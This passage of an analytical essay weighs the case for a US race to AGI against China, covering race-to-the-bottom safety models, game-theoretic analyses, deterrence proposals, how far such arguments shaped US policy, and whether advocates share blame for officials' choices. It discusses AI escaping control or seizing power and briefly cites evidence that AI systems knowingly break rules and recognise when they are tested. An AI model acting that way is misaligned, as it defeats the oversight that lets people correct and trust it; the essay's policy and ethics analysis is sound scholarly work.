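Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant all four assumptions and argue that racing would still be too dangerous. An AGI with the wrong goals might seize power, or a small group might misuse an obedient AGI. A rival might go to war to stop the project. Societies might collapse under a series of rapid disruptions, or gradually hand so much over to AI that people lost control without anyone intending it. Making AI do what its developers want would prevent only the first of these disasters. Preventing the others would require laws, agreements and institutions, which take time to build.

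They also have a good reply to the claim that safety research needs more powerful AI. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. A test that finds a dangerous flaw is also of little use if the developer can't stop without falling behind in the race.

The advantage may not be decisive anyway. A country might need to be far ahead of its rivals to dominate them, and those rivals could keep up by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. Mateusz, who writes for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being much more powerful than its opponents. Advocates can reply that AI might improve itself so quickly that a small lead became a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that this speed would make it harder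 for anyone to stay in control of the AI. A decisive advantage is then less likely, but a winner that did stay in control would still gain enormously.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that the assumptions behind racing are themselves reasons not to race. If superintelligence could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. They see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

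- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then America would have nobody to race.
- America might keep its project secret, but the data centres would be hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

They add that losing control of a machine able to defeat any army would be a disaster for the country that built it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it could overpower their own government, so Americans could lose their democracy by winning a race meant to defend it.

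Rendall and colleagues' argument about war is weaker than it looks. Aschenbrenner didn't think China had grasped the importance of superintelligence yet, but he expected it to, and a country can sensibly want a lead over a rival that hasn't started competing. They also give reasons to doubt that China would attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, so an advocate of racing can't treat the danger as negligible.

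Rendall and colleagues list other conditions that Aschenbrenner's plan depended on. After America won, China would have to accept its safety rules, or America would have to disarm China without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to care about safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would have the right goals. Aschenbrenner couldn't have known in June 2024 who would win that November's election. But he was proposing to give a future government extraordinary power, so he needed to allow for one that didn't share his caution.

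Gwern asks in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* what America would do if it got AGI a year before China. It could try to cripple Chinese projects by hacking them, ask the United Nations to approve air strikes, share the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. Gwern thinks advocates should say which of these they want and why a government would do it. Aschenbrenner and Amodei at least outlined an answer, since both wanted to offer rivals a deal from a position of strength. The commissioners who proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI did not say what should happen after it succeeded.

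### How a race can make everyone less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of developers who take fewer precautions to win. Each of *n* teams has a random level of ability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

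Suppose no team knows its own ability or anyone else's. A team that gives up a tiny amount of safety, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it has a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is more dangerous by *ε*, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

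The table applies their formulas with *µ* set to 2 and shows the chance of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race turns out to be more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. Without that knowledge, teams can't tell that they are weak or that a rival is close behind, so they have less reason to take desperate risks.

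In a model of an AI race where every team knows the others' ability, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a leader that is ahead by 1 can be completely safe, but a leader that is ahead by only 0.1 runs a 90% risk of disaster. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a long lead makes a race safer and that a close race is the most dangerous kind. But a public campaign to win could alarm the rival into speeding up, which would make the race closer, and could raise enmity by persuading each side that losing would be as bad as a catastrophe.

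The result about knowledge doesn't hold in every model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes later work in which publicly revealing capabilities reduces the risk, except in fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. In the model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), even a warning can give a rival useful information. Dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a lab that reports one also reveals that it is probably making progress. The rival learns that rushing is riskier than it thought, but also that it may need to rush to catch up. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were losing.

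### When is it better to hold back?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from RAND, asked when two countries would choose to speed up. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either speeds up, both pay a cost, *c*, for the added risk of catastrophe. Let *x* be the chance that a country going at normal speed still beats one that speeds up. Two countries going at the same speed each have a 50% chance, so speeding up alone is worthwhile only if

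(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and *x* is 0.3. A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the added risk lowers its expected payoff by less than 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both will race. If the risk lowers it by more, they are in an assurance game, and each will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

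People who argue for racing should weigh the danger of going fast against how much it would lower the chance of losing, but they often weigh it against the horror of losing itself. If a country is already well ahead, going fast may lower that chance only slightly, and the commissioners themselves reported in 2024 that America led in chips, computing power and models.

In both of RAND's games, a country should speed up if it expects its rival to. That follows from the assumption that the first country to speed up creates all the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that if the second country to speed up adds to the danger, holding back could still be the better choice. They also found that cooperation is harder to sustain when AGI seems close, because countries then have less to gain from the years before it arrives.

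The risk of losing control can also change the choice. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, neither side gains or loses anything if both hold back. Let *W* be the value of winning with a safe superintelligence, *D* the harm if the winner loses control, and *q* the chance that this happens. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, so it is a mistake if

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

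If losing control is as bad as winning is good, *q* has to be above 50% for holding back to be better, which is close to what Ash assumed. If it is nine times as bad, *q* only has to be above 10%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, holding back is better if losing control is at least six times as bad as winning is good. Most people would probably say human extinction is much worse than that, but an advocate who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably disagree with them about racing.

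Two sides that both prefer mutual restraint may still race if neither trusts the other. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider these outcomes equally bad, so they build it. Inspections that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse their choice. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) uses a model of competing firms to show that doubts about whether rivals are rational can make ruinous racing unavoidable. Advocates who wrongly portray a rival as reckless could therefore help cause such a race.

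Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a game to argue for restraint, but their conclusion depends heavily on how well cooperation would work. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the payoffs for racing to allow for its dangers and for the chance that the advantage won't be decisive. Even then, racing is never worse than holding back, whatever the rival does. Restraint becomes clearly better only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They could have strengthened their case by including the danger that a country racing alone might lose control of its AI. They don't say whether America should race if China were certain to do so regardless, because they think nobody could be certain of that, but this leaves the question open for someone who is nearly certain.

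### Deterrence and caution

Governments have options besides a crash programme and trusting China to hold back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence instead of a Manhattan Project. Under their plan, a state that tried to build superintelligence could expect its rivals to stop it, preferably by secret sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. If every government understood this, none would try. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

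Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, and Wang had published his "AI war" advertisement about six weeks earlier. They then warned, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". These positions can be consistent, because a government can compete hard in chips, research and weapons without racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman make the same distinction, so their objections hardly apply to most of what the NSCAI proposed in 2021.

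Deterrence has its own dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if data centres became too secure to hack, governments could stop a rival's project only with missiles, and one might fire them because it was mistaken about what the rival was building. Deterrence also works only if each government already believes that its rivals will act. And it may not last, since better algorithms and chips would make it possible to build powerful AI without huge, easily found data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether governments should try deterrence, though it could at least give them time to negotiate.

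Export controls are another way to buy time, because they slow a rival without requiring America to speed up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the larger lead would let the leader be more careful. But controls could also increase enmity and push China to make better chips. And they make America safer only if its companies use the extra time for safety. The coalition that Amodei proposed in 2024 would have restricted its rivals' chips while scaling up quickly, so it might have used up the time it gained. His later calls for AI to improve more slowly fit better with using export controls to buy time.

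Some precautions would help whatever China did. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making America better able to withstand attacks and accidents on the way to AGI, rather than racing or slowing down. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share what they learn about keeping AI under control, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. America would benefit from such sharing even if it lost the race, since a Chinese superintelligence that escaped control would be a disaster for Americans too.

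### What could a reasonable person have believed in 2024?

A reasonable person in 2024 could have believed that AGI might arrive within a decade, that it might give its owner a decisive advantage, and that China might start racing once it noticed. They could also have doubted that a treaty would work, since nobody had shown how to check that a country was complying. Given those views, it was reasonable to want America to stay ahead and guard its labs from spies.

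A reasonable person could not have believed that racing was safe. In 2023, many leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ten years earlier, Armstrong and colleagues had described how a race erodes safety. The public evidence also did not support the belief that China was already racing to AGI. This matters because the case for a crash programme is much weaker if China might still hold back.

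The call for a crash programme was probably a mistake. America was already ahead, so it had less to gain from going faster, and it risked starting a race that China had shown no public sign of running. Protecting the labs, limiting chip exports and working on safety would have kept most of the benefits of a lead at lower risk. But this judgement depends on guesses about how likely AI is to escape control and how China would respond, and well-informed people disagree about both.

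### Mistakes and culpable mistakes

W. K. Clifford argued that a shipowner who stifles his doubts about whether his ship is seaworthy is just as guilty if it arrives safely. Blame for advocating a race should likewise depend on whether advocates took the dangers seriously, compared racing with the alternatives and made their confidence fit the evidence, not on whether they were right. They didn't have to answer arguments that nobody had yet made. For example, Katzke and Futerman's paper is dated December 2024, a month after the commission's report and six months after Aschenbrenner's manuscript.

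Aschenbrenner does fairly well by this standard, since he discussed the main dangers and gave reasons for rejecting an early treaty. He was weaker on the danger that Americans might abuse the power he wanted them to have. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he hoped to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", but the people who wrote the Constitution never had to restrain a president with a superintelligence. He may well have been wrong about racing, but mostly in a way that a serious person could be.

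The commissioners are harder to excuse, because their recommendation had no safety conditions. They may have discussed the dangers in private, but they should have shown Congress what could go wrong and how they weighed it, even if they were right to want the programme.

An advocate who makes the same case in 2026 has less excuse than one who made it in 2024. The main objections have been in print for over a year. Rendall and colleagues also cite evidence that AI systems now knowingly break rules meant to constrain them and often recognise when someone is testing them. Advocates can still argue for a race, but they must explain how the winner would keep control of the AI systems it built.

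## Did these texts change policy?

Critics who blame Aschenbrenner or the USCC for making an AI race more likely need evidence that officials, voters or Chinese leaders acted differently because of these texts. Such evidence exists for the NSCAI, but it is much weaker for the better-known texts of 2024 and 2025.

The table grades six possible cases of influence. "Documented" means that participants in a decision, or official records, link the decision to the argument or its authors. "Plausible" means that the argument probably reached the officials and they acted roughly in line with it, but they had other reasons that might have been enough. "Merely later" means that little besides the order of events links the decision to the argument.

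| Possible influence | Later event | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| NSCAI's staff and research | Chip export controls, October 2022 | Documented |
| The argument about competing with China | CHIPS and Science Act, August 2022 | Documented |
| Warnings that regulation would help China | Veto of California's SB 1047, September 2024 | Plausible |
| Companies' submissions and Wang's letter | "Winning the Race" plan, July 2025 | Plausible |
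| The USCC's call for an AGI programme | Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Merely later |
| American calls for a race to AGI | Chinese AI plans, 2025–26 | Merely later |

Similar wording is poor evidence of influence when the wording is already common. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that an essay influenced a government plan, then notices that both mention a "race". If officials would use the word 95% of the time under the essay's influence and 80% of the time without it, the estimate should rise only to 54%. An interview in which an official describes using the essay's research is much stronger evidence. If the chance of getting such an interview is 40% with influence and 5% without, the estimate should rise from 50% to 89%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the grades depend more on testimony than on shared slogans.

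### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. Aschenbrenner's, Amodei's and Wang's calls for a race can't have caused this decision, and neither can the USCC's AGI recommendation, because they all came in 2024 or 2025. The NSCAI had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in its report 19 months before the decision.

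For their Carnegie Endowment study *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, Chivvis and Hsia (2026) interviewed 33 former Biden officials and compared their accounts with public statements and press reports. They found that Chris McGuire, the NSCAI's former director of research, had joined the technology team at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates the president's foreign and security policy. McGuire and Tarun Chhabra, who came from the research centre CSET, led the search for weak points in the chip supply chain and legal ways to exploit them. CSET's director, Jason Matheny, also moved to the White House.

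The research mattered as well as the people. Treasury officials objected that China would respond by building its own chip industry, which would leave it less dependent on America and perhaps just as capable. Supporters of the controls could cite studies by CSET and the NSCAI to answer that China would find this very hard, because it lacked the expertise to make the necessary equipment.

Even so, the NSC's plan took more than a year to get through the government. Senior officials approved the general approach in the summer of 2021 and had a first plan by the end of that year, but the Treasury and the Commerce Department resisted, and chipmakers lobbied hard against it. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that China's angry reaction to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 "enabled us to pull the trigger". Biden sided with the NSC because he thought it was common sense not to give China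 technology that could endanger American lives, a reason that didn't depend on any belief about AGI.

The controls also went further than the NSCAI had asked. According to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, the commissioners wanted to formalize the longstanding practice of keeping China's chip industry two generations behind. Biden's officials dropped that target because China could link many older chips to match the power of newer ones. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, stated the new aim, which Klumpp and Hensing (2024) quote in their title, *As Large of a Lead as Possible*. The NSCAI therefore shares causal responsibility for the controls, but officials chose how severe to make them.

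Transformer lists fear of losing a race to AGI as a partial cause of the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, traces them to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by controlling the chips it needs. Triolo thinks researchers were first concerned with misuse of AI in general, and that the focus narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. Chivvis and Hsia's interviews partly support Triolo's account, since NSC officials believed that small restrictions on computing power would have large effects on AI later. But the same officials also worried about China's armed forces catching up, and Transformer reports that key members of the administration became more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared, a month after the controls.

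The former officials interviewed may exaggerate their own foresight, as Chivvis and Hsia acknowledge. A report may also have changed very little if people who helped write it then carried out its ideas in government. McGuire, for example, could have taken the same views to the White House if the NSCAI had published nothing. The NSCAI's research appears to have helped the controls' supporters win an argument, but nothing in the interviews suggests that its talk of winning a competition helped them.

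The CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed two months before the controls, is a clearer case of talk about China changing votes. It provided $52.7 billion, mostly for making chips in America. Chivvis and Hsia report that presenting it as a way to compete with China helped the White House win over some Republicans in a divided Congress. The argument did not always work. Senator Tom Cotton still attacked the bill as a distraction from military spending, and most of Biden's other economic proposals failed despite the China argument, including a sovereign wealth fund to secure supply chains. Samm Sacks of New America exaggerated in describing an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The winning argument was about competition with China in general, and many politicians were making it, so no single author can take much credit or blame for it.

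### The Manhattan Project that Congress didn't create

Two years after the USCC asked Congress to establish and fund a programme to race to AGI, Congress had not done so, even though the commissioners had official standing, had voted unanimously and had put the recommendation at the top of their list. This is the best evidence that alarming texts do not easily become policy.

On 24 November 2025, a year after the report, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He justified it partly by citing a race for technological dominance. But he ordered the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI so that researchers could make discoveries faster, which is a different goal from acquiring AGI before China.

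The shared Manhattan Project comparison doesn't show that Trump's staff took the idea from the USCC either. Americans have compared big technology programmes to the Manhattan Project for decades, and Sam Altman was already telling intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017. According to Transformer, he also told them that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official wasn't persuaded and concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch".

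The USCC may have had smaller effects. Its proposal received wide coverage, and Rendall and colleagues cite it as a sign that the idea of a race had taken hold in the United States. Reading about a crash programme might have made a more modest AI bill easier to support, even for a lawmaker who would never vote for the programme itself. Such influence does occur in politics, but it is very hard to detect, and critics who rely on it should acknowledge that they are guessing.

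### Companies and the 2025 action plan

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the race story from 2017 to 2025 and how technology companies used it to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu's history in Transformer, which draws on the paper, compares what companies said in advertisements, testimony and submissions with what the government did next. Liu also tracks the movement of people and money between companies, foundations, think tanks and official posts.

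This method is good at showing that the argument was widespread. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The method is less good at showing what the argument achieved, because we can't observe what Washington would have done if nobody had mentioned China. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more military spending on AI to counter China, and the Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But the NSCAI had also asked for a large increase, and generals who watched AI improve might have wanted one anyway.

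The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 raises the same difficulty. When the White House asked for comments that spring, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and used the rivalry to support every proposal, from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules for training AI. The plan did promise faster construction, fewer regulatory barriers and more use of AI by the government. Michael Kratsios, one of the three officials who signed its introduction, had been a managing director at Wang's company, so Wang's message could easily have reached the White House.

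Even so, Trump needed little persuading. His 2017 National Security Strategy had already promised that America would "raise [its] competitive game" against China, and he revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, before Wang's advertisement appeared. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, which gave officials another reason to talk about a race. David Sacks said the release showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. The companies may have supplied some of the plan's contents, but it could easily have had the same title without them.

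Biden's officials had been just as preoccupied with China in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios reporters, who recalled from background conversations with Biden's senior team that "Every move, every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us". This is strong evidence of what the officials believed by January 2025, but it doesn't show who convinced them. Some had arrived in 2021 with firm views about Chinese technology.

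### An argument against regulation

The race argument has also become a standard reply to proposals for AI safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) studied how companies interfere with AI rules. It concluded that companies often say red tape can harm the national interest, according to Irish Tech News' *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says the race argument now also helps American companies win government support.

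These studies establish that companies often use the argument. Two votes help show how well it works. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the most powerful AI models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses. He may also have worried about China, or just about California's technology companies.

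In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Abiri notes that supporters said America would otherwise lose the arms race to China. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Powerful backers of the race argument, including Senator Ted Cruz, couldn't overcome other senators' reluctance to override their own states. In September, Cruz was still arguing that beating China should come before regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

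Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for industry influence at an earlier stage. Leach coded about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, grouping short passages into themes. Witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed three ideas: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with the nation's values and interests. Leach calls the last idea "AI nationalism". Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, wanted to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead", and Senator Chris Coons contrasted AI that serves democracy with AI that serves the Chinese Communist Party.

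Leach concludes that senators took up ideas that industry witnesses had laid out, but the quotations don't establish that order. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle. Leach quotes Dally using the same image, but Dally spoke at the third hearing. Coons also spoke at the first hearing, four hearings before the start-up founder whom Leach quotes warning against a Chinese approach to regulation. Senators had been hearing about China for years before any of these witnesses testified. The study is better evidence that companies and senators talked in similar ways than that either learned to do so from the other.

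### One argument, opposite policies

If race advocates controlled American policy, the government would probably not allow sales of advanced chips to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It reversed the decision in July, the same month it published "Winning the Race", and then went ahead with a plan to allow such sales in return for 15% of the revenue. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has found that China legally buys large volumes of advanced AI chips.

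At an Axios event that September, Amodei said that selling these chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, whose company AMD makes them, agreed with restricting the most advanced chips but wanted American technology to spread around the world. David Sacks goes further and argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the export of American chips, data storage and AI models as the administration's new priority.

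Everyone in this dispute says that America should stay ahead, and a chip company and its fiercest critic can both appeal to victory over China. This suggests that the race framing has affected how people in Washington justify policies more than which policies they choose. Proposals that are hard to present as a way to win, such as a joint safety agreement or a slowdown, probably lose out.

There is some evidence that the arms race framing made cooperation more embarrassing to advocate. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real danger to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. But the framing did not make cooperation impossible to pursue. Transformer also cites a Wall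 Street Journal report that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

### What the public makes of it

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI arms race on 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told every participant that analysts believed such a race was beginning between the United States and China. One group then read a nationalist message about staying ahead, another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read nothing more. All participants then said how much they agreed with investing more in military AI and with working hard to cooperate with China.

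The nationalist message made little difference to either answer. The message about danger reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%.

Because Zhang and Dafoe assigned the messages at random, a difference between the groups is probably due to the messages, which histories and interviews can't establish in the same way. But since even the control group read that a race was beginning, the experiment measured the effect of urging people to win, not of telling them that a race exists. The subjects were also ordinary citizens who read one paragraph once, so the result is weak evidence about how years of repetition affect officials. It is evidence against the idea that hearing a call to win is enough to make Americans want a military race, at least in 2018, before most of them had used a chatbot.

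### What reached Beijing

According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), the US chip controls turned the trade war of Trump's first term into a struggle for technological supremacy and set off a cycle of retaliation, in which China restricted American access to critical minerals and rare earths. The controls are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have held it back, according to Phenomenal World. Biden's officials expected trouble, so they developed the controls in relative secrecy to keep China from learning how far they meant to go.

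The NSCAI's former staff and its research helped to produce controls that China responded to, so the commission can be linked indirectly to Chinese behaviour. But the rivalry was already serious. Trump had blacklisted Huawei and started the trade war before the commission delivered its final report.

Evidence that the essays themselves alarmed Beijing is far weaker. Triolo wrote in 2025 that Chinese officials were "certainly now aware" of the American belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, but probably had not thought through its implications. His impression deserves some weight because he meets Chinese AI specialists and joined a closed-door session with some of them in Paris that February. However, he quotes no Chinese official. The conference participant in Shanghai who complained about the 2025 action plan was reacting to a government document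 rather than to one of the essays.

China's later plans show no clear sign that *Situational Awareness* alerted the country's leaders to a race for AGI. The AI+ Initiative, published 14 months after the essay, never mentions AGI, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 repeats an ambiguous term that the Politburo had already used in 2023. The leaders may still have reacted in ways they did not make public. Chivvis and Hsia warn that even their account of how Beijing responded to official American policy is tentative, because scholars can't yet read the internal Chinese records.

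## Are advocates to blame for what officials later decided?

Biden's officials could have read the NSCAI's research on chips and still left the export rules alone. Their choice to restrict exports was an intervening decision, a free choice by someone else that comes between an act and the harm that follows. Every race advocate outside government can point to such a decision, because none of them had the power to start a programme or repeal a rule. Some people think the officials' choice clears the advocates completely.

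### When a free choice breaks the chain

The best-known defence of this view is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They wrote that "the free, deliberate and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility (quoted in Bazargan-Forward, *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, 2016). If a builder leaves a ladder against a wall and a burglar climbs it, the burglar is legally responsible for the theft.

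The rule protects race advocates less than it seems to. It applies only when the second person intends the harm or recklessly risks it, and an official who sincerely believes that an AGI programme will keep the country safe may do neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation in the Law*, the second person must also act independently of any motive that the first supplied. The burglar wanted to steal before he saw the ladder, but an official who starts a programme because an essay convinced her that China was racing got her motive from the essay. If she had wanted the programme for years and quoted the essay only to win support for it, the essay's author would have a better defence.

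### Persuasion, law and blame

In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), T. M. Scanlon argued that some harms cannot justify legal restrictions on speech, even if they would not have happened without the speech. They include harmful acts that people commit only because a speaker led them to think those acts worth doing. Scanlon reasoned that autonomous people decide for themselves what to believe and do, so a listener who acts on an argument has made his own judgement. A government that banned the argument to stop people from agreeing with it would take that decision away from them. Scanlon would still have let the law stop someone from handing out a simple recipe for nerve gas, because a recipe gives people the means to do harm rather than a reason to do it.

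On this principle, the American government could not ban *Situational Awareness* on the ground that it might persuade Congress to race. Scanlon later lost faith in much of his argument, and the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2026) calls the 1972 paper "mostly now disowned by him". But even if the principle is right, it only covers what the law may restrict.

Suppose a columnist persuades a town council to remove the lifeguards from its beach, without looking up how many swimmers they rescue, and a child drowns. Few people would want the state to be able to prosecute him for persuading the council, but the child's parents could still reasonably blame him for not looking up the figures.

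If analysts expected to be blamed for everything a reader might do, some would keep useful warnings to themselves. That is a good reason not to blame speakers for every harm that follows, but they can still be blamed for harms they could have foreseen and should have tried to avoid.

### How blame can pass through someone else

Joel Feinberg argued in *Causing Voluntary Actions* (1966) that one person can cause another to act freely. A tourist who asks a local for directions causes the local to answer, although the local could have walked on. Blomberg (2023) gives another example in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and that if he tells Omar, there is an 80% chance Mouzone will die. He tells Omar the truth, and Omar freely kills Mouzone. Blomberg thinks Stringer is just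 as much to blame as if he had fired the gun himself, because he would have intended and foreseen the death in both cases.

Stringer's blame doesn't reduce Omar's. Blomberg rejects the idea that blame is a pie, in which a bigger slice for one person leaves less for everyone else. Michael Zimmerman had criticised the same idea in *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985), arguing that a later person's free choice doesn't in itself reduce the first person's responsibility. So a critic can blame an adviser without excusing the president who took the advice.

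Stringer wanted a murder, but nothing suggests that any race advocate wanted a catastrophe. Blomberg thinks people can also be to blame, though less than fully, for wrongs they recklessly or negligently lead others to commit. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) asked why the criminal law mostly doesn't hold people liable in such cases. In one of his examples, a bedridden man gives a known burglar the combination to his employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch him some papers. The burglar later robs the safe. The man knew this might happen, but the law doesn't treat him as an accomplice because he didn't intend it.

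Kadish traced this leniency mainly to an ethic of individualism, under which people needn't limit their lawful behaviour because of wrongs others might commit. He doubted that the ethic was sound, but he opposed creating a crime of reckless complicity because he thought America already overused its criminal law. He also noted that New York's law on facilitating crimes covers help but not encouragement, apparently because punishing words would discourage lawful conduct more than punishing help does. These are reasons not to imprison the man with the safe, but his employer could still blame him.

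An advocate usually adds less risk than the official who acts. Suppose an essay raises the chance of a crash programme from 5% to 15%, and the programme would have a 20% chance of causing disaster. The essay adds two percentage points to the risk of disaster, while the official who launches the programme adds 20. Bazargan-Forward makes the same calculation in general terms, though he also shows that the person who acts first sometimes creates the larger risk. This difference is a reason to blame the advocate less, but adding two points to the risk of disaster is still serious.

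Complicity means contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that a person is complicit only if they contribute voluntarily and know, or should know, that they are contributing and that the other person's act is wrong. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes complicity worse but isn't necessary for it. They argue that how much blame the contributor deserves also depends on how bad the wrong was, how responsible the contributor was for contributing, and how much the contribution did.

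If officials made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, they did nothing wrong, so there was no wrongdoing for an advocate to be complicit in. But if an official acted reasonably on false information, the person who misled her may be the only one to blame.

### Four tests and three advocates

These arguments suggest four conditions under which blame for an official's decision can reach an advocate:

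- The advocate intended the decision.
- The advocate foresaw the decision and its dangers, or should have.
- The official relied on the advocate as a trusted adviser.
- The advocate misled the official, so that the choice was not informed.

No single condition is always necessary, but an advocate who meets several bears more responsibility. Trust matters because an adviser does more than offer an opinion. In *The Responsibility of Advisers* (2004), Dennis Thompson disputes the common assumption that advisers bear no responsibility for decisions that go wrong. He considers three excuses: that the adviser did not cause the decision, did not intend its results, or was only doing a job. He finds some truth in each, but thinks none is enough to settle whether the adviser is responsible.

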